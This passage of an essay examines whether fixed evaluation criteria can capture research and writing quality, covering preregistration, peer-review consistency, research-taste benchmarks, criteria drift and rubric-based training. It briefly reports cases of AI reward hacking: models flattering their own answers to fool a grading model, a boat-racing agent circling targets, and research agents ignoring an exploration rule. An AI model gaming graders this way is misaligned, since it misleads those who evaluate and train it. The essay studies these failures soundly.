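In 2018 a group of 72 researchers proposed lowering the threshold for new discoveries to 0.005. Particle physicists and geneticists already used much stricter thresholds. At 0.005, studies of the same size as those in the example would give about 50 correct positives and between four and five false ones. About 8% of the findings would then be false, but scientists would miss half of the real effects instead of a fifth. Other researchers replied that each study should justify its own threshold, and some wanted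 to abandon the term "statistically significant". The researchers in this debate all wanted fewer false findings, but they disagreed about how much to give up to get them.

### Preregistration, replication and checklists

Preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before collecting data, is meant to stop them from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. The drop suggests that many earlier successes depended on choosing the outcome measure after seeing the results, though other things may also have changed.

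A preregistered plan has little effect if nobody reads it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found only nine that had reported their outcomes as planned. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles, which found that reviewers mentioned looking at the preregistration for only 14% of them. Some journals now review the plan and agree to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. In psychology, about 44% of such papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

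Hullman objects to making preregistration compulsory, because using the same data twice doesn't by itself invalidate a conclusion. A statistician can correct for having run twenty tests, for example, or report the result as exploratory. A strict requirement would also favour questions that researchers can state precisely in advance. Nobody could have preregistered a study of the neutrinos from the supernova of 1987, which arrived at detectors that physicists had built mainly to look for proton decay.

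Replication tests a finding by running the study again. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. While 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, only 36% of the replications did. The project exposed a real problem, but significance is a poor test of whether a replication succeeded. Even when an effect is real, a replication with a 50% chance of detecting it will fail half the time. A false effect can also replicate every time if each laboratory makes the same mistake. Hullman gives the example of AI models that consistently beat their rivals because some test answers leaked into their training data.

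Some reformers want authors to run every reasonable analysis of the data and show how often the result holds, which is called a multiverse analysis. Hullman replies that the analyses are not a random sample, so a result that holds in 80% of them does not have an 80% chance of being true. Adding fifty variants of a bad analysis changes the percentage without adding evidence. AI also makes it easier to run more analyses. Under one model she cites, economics papers would need about 7,000 checks instead of the usual 50 to keep the same rate of false discoveries.

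Authors use checklists to report whether they have done things like releasing their code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research automatically, most of them built on language models. The developers of 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported any method for checking that their results were new. Most of these systems would therefore pass a checklist item on code release, but this wouldn't show whether anyone could verify their claims. Ding and colleagues respond with a longer checklist that ties each disclosure to the failure it should reveal. Their coders agreed less about novelty than about what had been released, so even filling in the checklist took some judgement.

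### Are these rules more than heuristics?

Hullman belongs to a movement called critical metascience, which argues that reformers have oversold such rules. She distinguishes integrity filtering from epistemic filtering. An integrity filter checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance whether its citations exist and its code produces the reported numbers. An epistemic filter uses signs such as preregistration or robustness to decide whether the science is good. She supports using AI for integrity checks, and there are many problems for it to find. Thais and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025.

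She thinks epistemic filters need much more justification than their developers give. A sign can be useful for one decision and useless for another. The value of a signal $s$ to an editor who must choose an action $a$ is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta) \mid s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)],$$

where $\theta$ is the fact she cares about and $u$ is how good the action turns out to be. Suppose she publishes any result that is more likely than not to have the right direction, and 90% do. If a failed replication lowers this to 75%, she still publishes, so the replication was worth nothing for that decision. Hullman ran a calculation of this kind with a model fitted to psychology studies. Neither statistical significance nor an exact replication helped to decide whether a reported effect had the right direction, but both helped to decide whether it was large compared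 with the noise.

Her paper shows that several popular signs are neither necessary nor sufficient for good science, and that researchers have not found a set that is both. She also states that no such set exists independently of context, but that doesn't follow from the failures so far. She recommends saying exactly which fact a signal is evidence for, which decision it should affect, and how authors might adapt to it. Someone could write a fairly good contract by following that advice.

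Hullman is more convincing about gaming. Other critics want to ban AI reviewers until tests show that authors can't game them. She replies that any reviewer relying on proxies will reward authors for improving the proxies. If a conference rewards results that hold under every variation, researchers may avoid methods that work very well in some settings and badly in others. She suggests that this might have discouraged early work on large language models.

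### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review is the usual alternative to fixed rules, and NeurIPS has measured how consistent it is. In a 2014 experiment, two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9% (NeurIPS, 2021). In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23%.

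These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. If the two committees in 2014 had each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 37.5\%$ of them, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.31. In 2021 it was about 0.35.

By NeurIPS's count, the two committees in 2021 made 401 recommendations to accept. About 203 were for papers that only one committee accepted, and the other 198 were for 99 papers that both accepted. So if one committee accepted a paper, the other had only about an even chance of accepting it too.

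Reviewers seem better at spotting bad papers than at ranking good ones. Seven years after the 2014 conference, the scores of accepted papers showed no correlation with their citation counts, while the scores of rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, did predict citations. Accepted papers all have fairly similar scores, which may partly explain the lack of correlation. Still, the pattern resembles Kulka's view that rules can show that a work is bad but never that it is good.

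The organisers also found that co-authors disagree about which of their joint papers is best. In *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, they suggest that there may be "no objectively right answer" about a paper's quality. Disagreement alone can't show this, because tired reviewers would also disagree about questions that have right answers. To tell which is the case, we would need to know why people disagree.

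### Why researchers disagree about proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected such reasons while building a test of research judgement at Anthropic. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that a language model had written. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, so partners could not raise it just by giving in to each other.

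Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but each of these groups had only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the rise could be chance.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that researcher about 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues deliberately left out close pairs, so the 77% covers only the clearest cases.

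They also had a language model sort the recorded disagreements by cause. The last column of the table gives an estimate of whether each kind of disagreement would remain even with unlimited time and full knowledge of the facts.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | No |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | No |
| One didn't know about earlier work | 9% | No |
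| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Probably not |
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% | No, though it might take years to settle |
| Different views of importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to combine them | 21% | Probably |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

About a fifth of the disagreements were of the kind Kuhn described, in which people share a list of values but apply or weigh them differently. At least half had causes that more care or more facts could remove. If the same holds for referees, the renegotiation argument applies to a substantial minority of their disagreements, and error and ignorance explain more. But ten researchers in one young field are a small sample, and people judging finished papers may disagree for other reasons.

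Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, the best score of any model in the August 2026 study. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Most other models did no better than guessing. If researchers and labels err independently and equally often, 77% agreement between them means that each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge of the shared preference would also score about that.

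Part of the shortfall looks more like a failure to follow the rubric than a lack of taste. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. If the 69% and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of those 18 right, which is worse than guessing. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway, and they improved by 17 percentage points when the experimenters removed the question.

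### Models that do the research themselves

Stronger models have come out since then. None of the evaluations that models designed for METR in November 2026 was good enough to use. But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR rated some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is clear progress on a task that has no automatic checker. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR had only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. On tasks with a checkable answer, the length of work models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

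Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found the same weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved software tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had trouble deciding when to give up, as astronomers did with Vulcan. They began with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The expert who graded its paper called this conclusion "a huge leap".

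A written rule didn't prevent it. The experimenters had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. One agent settled on its method after five hours. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which any formal checker could have caught.

AI reviewers were better at finding faults than at ranking them. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. It listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

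Agents that choose their own questions seem to have a related problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions.

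Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better researchers, much as proof checkers have helped train better mathematicians. Their own reviewer may have recognised bad work, or it may reject everything. To find out, someone would have to test it on papers that experts had accepted.

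## Standards that change as they are applied

Few historical cases clearly test premise 2, that communities sometimes rightly change their criteria, or premise 3, that the old criteria don't determine the change. The case for a moving Earth grew stronger mainly because the evidence improved, and snobbery alone may explain why Hume's contemporaries looked down on Bunyan. But one philosopher argued that some standards are bound to keep changing, and researchers have since observed people revising their criteria in a single sitting.

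### A championship with no points

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argues that people can't use some concepts properly without endlessly disputing their proper use. His examples include art, democracy and the Christian life.

He explains the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, where players only bowl at targets. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in height, swerve or spin. Nobody keeps score, there are no official judges, and play never stops. The champions are the team that plays the game best. Each team has loyal supporters and tries to win over floating ones. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may agree that it is the "effective" champion. The other supporters still call their own teams the true champions, because they think those teams play best. So the teams compete over what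 should count as winning as well as over the title.

A machine could identify the effective champions by counting supporters, and it might also predict next month's champions. Neither result would settle which team plays best, because people who support a less popular team already know they are outnumbered and support it anyway.

Gallie sets out conditions that a concept must meet to be contested in this way. It must name an achievement that people value as a whole but that has several parts, whose importance they can reasonably rank differently. Each side must also know that others use different criteria, and must have some appreciation of those criteria.

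A dispute that met only these conditions might still end, because experience could show that one ranking suited everybody best. Gallie therefore adds that the achievement must be "open", meaning that it can change considerably as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can prescribe or predict. For example, a different alley or a different light may bring out a virtue in one team's bowling that nobody had noticed.

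Openness is close to premises 2 and 3 combined, but Gallie mostly asserts it rather than arguing for it. He says that one person's proper use of such a concept gives others "no sure guide" to how that person will use it next. A guide that isn't sure can still be fairly good, so this doesn't rule out a contract that predicts most verdicts. The claim that nobody can predict the changes is also ambiguous, like premise 4. It could mean that people lack the foresight or that there is nothing to foresee.

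### Good writing, good science

"Good writing" meets most of the conditions easily. The five schools of readers that Diederich and colleagues found are much like Gallie's teams. All writing has both ideas and wording, just as all bowling has both speed and direction, so the schools notice the same qualities but emphasize different ones. "Good writing" less clearly meets the condition that each side knows about its rivals. Literary critics do, but a lawyer who grades student essays for a study may not know that other schools exist. Openness is plausible too. Gallie says of art that nobody can predict which new developments people will come to regard as worthwhile.

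Gallie treats science differently. Rival hypotheses also compete for support, but scientists generally agree on methods for deciding between them, even if they never fully formalise those methods. He says that most theories eventually suffer a "knock-out", but that no use of a contested concept ever does. That seems right for questions such as whether the Earth moves, but no experiment on neutrinos could refute the view that studying neutrinos matters less than studying cancer. By Gallie's reasoning, then, "well supported" is probably not an essentially contested term, but "significant" may well be.

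### Are they arguing about the same thing?

The obvious objection is that the teams' supporters merely mean different things by "champions", with some meaning the fastest bowlers and others the straightest. If they said so, they would have nothing left to dispute, and an official could award a prize for each. A journal could likewise replace its contested standard of quality with separate contracts for rigour, originality and clarity, and let readers choose among them.

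Gallie replies that the teams are contesting one title if they meet two requirements. First, they must all have developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition of teams whose play everyone accepts as the way to play. The exemplar combined speed, direction and spin in its bowling, so its admirers could reasonably disagree about which mattered most. Second, competition between the styles must plausibly develop the exemplar's achievement better than anything else would. Gallie admits that the first requirement doesn't fit art neatly, because there have been several independent artistic traditions.

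A shared origin is not enough to make two groups' differences a disagreement about the same standard. Rugby and association football both grew out of the games of English schools, and in the 1860s their players argued about the proper way to play football. They then wrote separate rules, and nobody now thinks that a rugby club and a soccer club disagree about who plays the game best.

Gallie's account of how supporters change sides gives better evidence that they are arguing about the same thing. Suppose one team gives a brilliant display of fast bowling. The display converts a wavering supporter of another team, worries that team's firmer supporters, who now expect their own side to match it, and makes even distant rivals take notice. If the rivals meant only "the straightest bowlers" by "champions", speed would be irrelevant to them. Their reaction suggests that they care about something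 broader. Editors could look for the same sign in referees. If a referee who cares mostly about rigour is sometimes persuaded by an argument from originality, he does not treat the two qualities as unrelated standards.

This account also gives a meaning to "rightly" in premise 2. Gallie thinks a conversion is justified, and not just explainable by psychology, when the argument behind it has some force even for people it fails to convert. But the justification depends on where the person started, so a supporter who started elsewhere might be equally justified in moving the opposite way. Gallie also concedes that some basic differences of attitude have no logical justification at all. The philosopher Barry Clarke complained that on such a view any eccentric use of a contested concept is as valid as any other. That goes too far, because some arguments have no force for anyone, and on Gallie's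 view those don't justify a conversion. But premise 2 requires that a frozen contract's old verdict has become wrong, and Gallie shows only that someone can reasonably abandon it.

### Nine people grading tweets

The best-known evidence that criteria change during use comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), in which nine people who built products with language models worked on a simple task. For each of 100 tweets, a model had listed up to three well-known people or other entities mentioned, with a sentence about each one. The participants had to assemble a set of automatic checks for these outputs. The tool they used suggested criteria, had them mark outputs good or bad, and then picked the checks that best matched their marks.

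The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes "criteria drift" and saw two kinds, both in the same five of the nine participants. These five wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they decided that only *most* of the entities had to be proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with grades already given.

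The rule against hashtags caused a different problem, because two participants interpreted it differently. One didn't want the model to list Nike at all if the tweet had mentioned it only as "#Nike". The other was happy to see Nike listed as long as the "#" was gone. The tool gave both the same program, which looked for the "#" character, so it suited only the second participant. Similarly, the critics in Hume's essay all praise elegance but mean different things by it.

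A study this small can show that drift happens, but not how common it is. It is striking that drift occurred in a task so much simpler than refereeing. Even in a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%, and these nine participants had answered a call on Twitter for people interested in the problem of checking automatic checkers. The study also had no comparison group that wrote criteria and reconsidered them later without grading anything, so some of the changes might have come from extra thought alone.

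Shankar and colleagues suspect that the participants' criteria wouldn't have settled even with another hour or two, because the participants were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. They compare this with courts, which keep meeting new cases. But the participants had 40 minutes at most with the tool, so the study couldn't test their suspicion.

Two years later, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on examples in *RubricCraft*, where language models wrote the rubrics. In their invented example, a user asks for a column of totals to be added to a spreadsheet. The rubric requires the column to exist, the sums to be right and the other sheets to stay unchanged. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the totals as numbers. Both pass, although the pasted totals will be wrong if somebody edits a figure. Few people would notice this gap by reading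 the rubric, but it is obvious when they compare the two attempts.

Hasanbeig and colleagues' system has models attempt each task, compares the attempts with the rubric, repairs any faults and then freezes the result. In a run that used attempts by only one model, 244 of 302 rubrics needed no repair. Those rubrics may still have had faults, because which faults came to light depended heavily on which attempts the system used. The researchers repeated the process on 259 of the tasks with attempts by three models instead. The single model's attempts had led to changes in 30 of these 259 rubrics and the three models' attempts led to changes in 29, but only nine rubrics were changed both times. If the two sets of changes had been unrelated, about three would have been changed both times.

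AI reviewers examined 19 of the repairs that only the varied attempts had prompted. They judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. Some of the bad repairs changed the rubric to allow a mistake that all three models made. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may similarly have got used to what the model produced, or they may have learned what they really wanted.

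### When every answer passes

Developers who train models against rubrics have run into a related problem. In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer $j$ gets a reward $R_j$ from the rubric. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with its group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

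Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. Early in training, eight answers might each meet between three and seven of them, and the model learns from the differences. Later, all eight may meet all ten. Every $R_j$ then equals the mean, and the model has nothing to learn from, even if one answer is much better than the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes this as inevitable for static rubrics. It also reports that rubrics are particularly poor at separating good work from excellent work. On a set of expert legal tasks, rankings from rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while rankings from pairwise comparisons reached 0.91.

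A model can also meet the criteria without giving a good answer, which is another instance of Goodhart's law. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe models that learned to praise their own answers, for example by announcing that the advice to come was the most relevant. The grading model often graded these answers as if the praise were true.

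Some problems with rubrics come from how they add up points, not from what they ask for. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that when every criterion earns a fixed share of the reward, a model can meet the easy ones and skip the one that matters. For example, if a rubric for medical advice gives one point for each of ten items, an answer that includes nine minor items but omits the warning to call an ambulance scores 90%. The paper proposes grouping the criteria so that a group gives credit only when an answer meets all of them. This grouping happens once, before training, and the criteria themselves never change. So the failure of one fixed rubric doesn't show that developers need one that changes, since a better fixed rubric may be enough.

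### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues let the rubric grow instead. They start with weighted criteria that people have written for each question, then repeat the following steps throughout training.

1. The model in its current state writes several answers to a question. A control model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step, also writes several.
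2. Another language model looks at eight pairs, each with one answer from either side. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights.
3. The system removes duplicates, which usually leaves about eight new criteria, and adds them to the original ones.
4. A grading model marks each answer as meeting or failing each criterion. The answer's reward is the weight it has earned, divided by the total of all the positive weights.
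5. Training adjusts the model towards the answers with higher rewards.

One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The original rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about what happens in acid. Comparing the two suggests a criterion that the rubric's writer hadn't thought of.

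The table gives results for a small model with seven billion parameters. The first three columns show how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model, and the last shows its accuracy on difficult science questions.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
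| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| The same rubrics, plus criteria added during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Most of the rise from 46.4% to 55.0% on AlpacaEval, the most impressive result, disappears after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. On the corrected measure, adding criteria during training did no better than adding a fixed list of general requirements before training. With the original model as the control, the corrected figure was slightly higher, at 31.5%. The gains on the other two tests are more convincing, though small. Comparing answers in pairs also worked better than having a model propose criteria from single answers, a method that scored 48.1% on AlpacaEval before the correction.

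Rezaei and colleagues justify their method on the assumption that there is a fixed set of true criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the true criteria would push the model's parameters, and $g_R$ the direction in which the written rubric pushes them. They prove that

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1.$$

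The square root measures how sensitive the model's answers are to its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. If the missing criteria weigh 6 in total and the system finds some that weigh 4, the largest possible error falls to a third of what it was. On this account, every new criterion is a discovery. The experiments fit this account. Rezaei and colleagues also scored the models against fixed rubrics written by people, and with the growing rubric that score rose slightly on general questions, from 61.0 to 63.2.

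### A rubric and a model that change together

In 2026 Li, Xin and colleagues, in *EvoLM*, went further and had one model learn to write both the answers and the rubrics. A second, much smaller model acts as judge and never changes. For 50 steps the rubric writer stays fixed while the model learns to write answers that score well. For the next 50 the model learns to write rubrics that help the judge tell good answers from bad ones. For a question $q$, a rubric $r$, a better answer $a^+$ and a worse answer $a^-$, the rubric writer's reward depends mainly on the margin

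$$J(q, r, a^+) - J(q, r, a^-),$$

where $J$ is the judge's score.

Nobody labels which answer is better, so the system usually has to rely on assumptions based on how the answers were produced. It treats answers from later in training as better than earlier ones, answers to the real question as better than answers to a question the model guessed, and answers written with the rubric in view as better than those written without it. The last of these comes close to assuming that the rubric is right.

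The resulting model averaged 69.3% on twelve tests, compared with 66.7% for one trained on rubrics by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The model trained on scores from a conventional learned judge with its own fixed standard did worst, averaging 59.7%, even though the judge predicted preferences with 86.4% accuracy on a standard test.

These results don't show that the rubrics changed *rightly* in the sense of premise 2. If the model had gradually become more long-winded, the system would have counted its later, longer answers as better, and the rubric writer could have learned to reward length. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn of such feedback loops when rubrics and models change together. The evidence that this didn't happen comes from outside the loop, mostly from tests in mathematics, programming and general knowledge with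 settled answers. As with Kuhn's chemists, the criteria changed, but the aim may have stayed the same.

### A rubric that fails for some standard

There is also a theorem that seems to settle the whole matter. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that every fixed, finite list of criteria fails completely for some standard of quality. Let $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ be the marks that a rubric gives, and let $R$ be the true quality of a response. For any choice of criteria there is an $R$ such that

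$$\min_{\alpha, \beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i - \beta\Big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}(R).$$

In words, no weighting of the criteria predicts $R$ any better than guessing the average every time.

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space with one dimension for every possible response. A rubric with $n$ criteria covers at most $n$ independent directions. If there are enough different responses, some direction is at right angles to all of them, and a standard that points that way has no correlation with any criterion or weighted sum of criteria.

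The theorem implies little, because it covers only weighted sums and many contracts aren't weighted sums. Suppose a rubric marks essays as clear (1) or unclear (−1), and as original (1) or unoriginal (−1). Suppose also that all four combinations are equally common and that an essay's true score is the product of its two marks. Clear essays then have an average true score of zero, and so do unclear, original and unoriginal ones, so no weighting of the two marks helps predict the score. But a program that multiplies the marks gets every essay right. The standard in this example is absurd, since it gives the top score to essays that are both unclear and unoriginal.

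More importantly, the theorem's quantifiers are in the wrong order for the renegotiation argument. Gupta and colleagues show that for every rubric there is a standard that defeats it. The argument requires a single standard, that of good science or good writing, to defeat every rubric. No standard does that in the theorem's sense, because a rubric whose only criterion is the standard itself predicts it perfectly. People may be unable to write that criterion down, but the theorem does not cover that limitation.

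*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* draws a much stronger conclusion, that the chance of a fixed rubric matching the true standard approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. That would be true if standards were picked at random. The best weighting of ten criteria would on average explain only 0.1% of the variation in a random standard across 10,001 essays. But actual standards for essays aren't random. Nearly all favour essays that make sense, and a rubric can include that criterion.

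The theorem also does not favour rubrics that adapt. In the system Gupta and colleagues propose, a language model writes new criteria for each question. The model stays the same, so the final score is still a fixed function of the question and the response. If we treat that score as the only criterion in a rubric, the theorem implies that there is a standard the score fails to predict. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that adaptive criteria escape the problem, and they say that their theorems are not meant to dispute how well fixed criteria perform in practice.

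### Finding out what one wanted all along

The strongest objection to premise 3 is that drift may just be how people discover a preference that never changed. The user who wants a column of totals didn't think to say that the totals should update, but she probably would have said so if asked. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues reported finding "some rules that aren't included in the prompt" while grading. Changing earlier grades also looks like discovery, since it treats the old grades as mistakes.

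If this is what happens when criteria change, then people's underlying preference already settles the new case, even though the written criteria don't. A contract fixed after an hour would be wrong, but one fixed after enough experience could stay right permanently. If people never manage to put the whole preference into words, the contract might have to be a model trained to judge.

The relaxed rule about proper nouns seems harder to explain as discovery, because the two participants might have kept requiring every entity to be a proper noun if a better model had written the outputs. Their criterion would then depend on which outputs they happened to see. That dependence doesn't by itself rule out discovery, though, since they may have wanted all along to reject only outputs that were poor compared with what was available. A frozen contract can express that preference, just as a teacher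 can decide in advance to give the top tenth of the class an A.

Several observations would help to tell discovery from renegotiation, though each could mislead. One is whether revisions become rarer. Suppose a referee's fixed preference involves 20 considerations that she hasn't yet put into words, and that each of them comes up in 5% of papers. The expected number of new ones that she discovers in the $t$-th paper is

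$$20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{\,t-1}.$$

This is 1 for the first paper, about 0.08 for the fiftieth and 0.006 for the hundredth. By then she has almost certainly found nearly everything. If she were still revising at the original rate after 500 papers, this simple picture of discovery would be hard to believe. However, she might have a long list of rare considerations, which would keep producing revisions for years. A steep decline would not prove discovery either, because people also stop revising when they get tired or want to look consistent. Revisions may also stop among familiar kinds of paper and start again when a new kind arrives, so researchers would need to introduce new kinds deliberately.

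They could also see whether separate groups converge. If several groups of referees judge the same papers without contact and end up with similar criteria, something they share is guiding them, which may be the truth about what makes evidence reliable or may be their training in the same few departments. If the groups end up with very different criteria, there is probably no single standard for the community to discover, although each group may have discovered its own. The two people who disagreed about "#Nike" may each have been discovering their own standard. In *TASTE*, discussion didn't bring the pairs of researchers closer together overall, but that is only slight evidence against convergence.

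Varying the order of cases may be the most revealing test. Two groups could judge the same 200 papers in opposite orders, then judge them all again without seeing their earlier verdicts. People who were only discovering a fixed preference should end up with the same standard, because by the end they have all seen the same papers. If people were making up the standard as they went, their early decisions would shape later ones, as precedents do in court. The second reading matters because some people, like the participant who graded for the sake of consistency, may stick to an early mistake and appear to be changing their standard even though their preference is fixed. Researchers could then show each group the other's criteria and ask which were better. If both groups chose the same set, the order had only delayed some of them in reaching it.

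None of the studies above did this. The two lists of repaired rubrics in *RubricCraft* come closest, but the systems that produced them had seen different attempts, not the same attempts in a different order. Different attempts would lead to different repairs even if the preference were fixed.

A community can also fail the test of order even when each of its members would pass. Suppose three editors must give one prize to paper X, Y or Z, and each editor has a settled ranking.

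| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First editor | X | Y | Z |
| Second editor | Y | Z | X |
| Third editor | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three editors prefer paper X to paper Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If they vote on X and Y first and then compare the winner with Z, Z gets the prize. If they start with Y and Z, X gets it. Even if each editor knew her own preferences completely, the prize would still depend on which two papers they voted on first. They could write a rule that fixes the order of the votes, but their preferences don't determine what that order should be.

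## Contracts that provide for their own revision

The three editors' rankings don't settle which papers to vote on first, but the editors can agree on an order before any papers arrive. A defender of contracts could similarly propose that a whole field let people change its criteria and freeze only the procedure for changing them. This is probably the best reply to the renegotiation argument, because the defender can accept that communities rightly change their criteria and still have something to freeze. Businesses have long written agreements this way, and economists have a theory that explains why.

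### Gaps that people leave on purpose

Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps because nobody thinks of everything, because writing out unlikely events isn't worth the effort, and because a court can't check some things, such as how hard a supplier tried. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they can plan to renegotiate or to let a third party, such as a court, fill the gap.

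In the 1980s and 1990s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that a contract that can't cover everything should specify who has the right to decide whatever it leaves out. They called this right residual control, and in their theory it belongs to whoever owns the asset in question. (Oliver Hart is not the legal philosopher who wrote about vehicles in the park.)

Who has this right matters even before anything unexpected happens. Suppose a bookbinder could spend 60 on learning a technique that would add 100 to the value of the books she makes for a publisher. Their contract doesn't mention the technique, so they would bargain over the extra 100 afterwards. If the publisher owns the only suitable machine, she can't use the technique without him. They would split the 100 equally, and since her 50 wouldn't cover the 60, she doesn't learn it. If she owns the machine,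 she could earn 80 of the 100 by working for other publishers, so she and the publisher would split only the remaining 20. She would get 90 in total, so she learns the technique. But the publisher then has less reason to make investments of his own.

A researcher who spends three years on a study takes a similar risk if the journal may change its criteria before she submits. Journals that agree to publish a study based on its plan give up part of their right to decide later, which makes it less risky for authors to test a hypothesis that may well turn out false. A procedure for revising criteria must therefore specify which papers the new criteria apply to, as well as who may revise them.

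Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that gaps matter less than this theory implies. If the parties know in advance what each possible outcome would be worth to them, they don't need to be able to describe the events that would lead to it. Instead of listing those events in the contract, they can agree on a procedure for describing them after they happen, with payments that make it costly to lie. But a journal may not know the value of a kind of paper that nobody has yet imagined.

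Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI systems. A reward function, which scores every action a system can take in every situation, is like a complete contract, and its designers can't foresee every situation either. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable. People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on building AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

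A contract that relies on custom can change in effect without being reworded. If a clause requires "reasonable packaging", nobody has to amend it when the trade adopts better boxes. But a machine can apply the clause only if somebody keeps updating its data on what the trade considers reasonable.

### How long to freeze a rule

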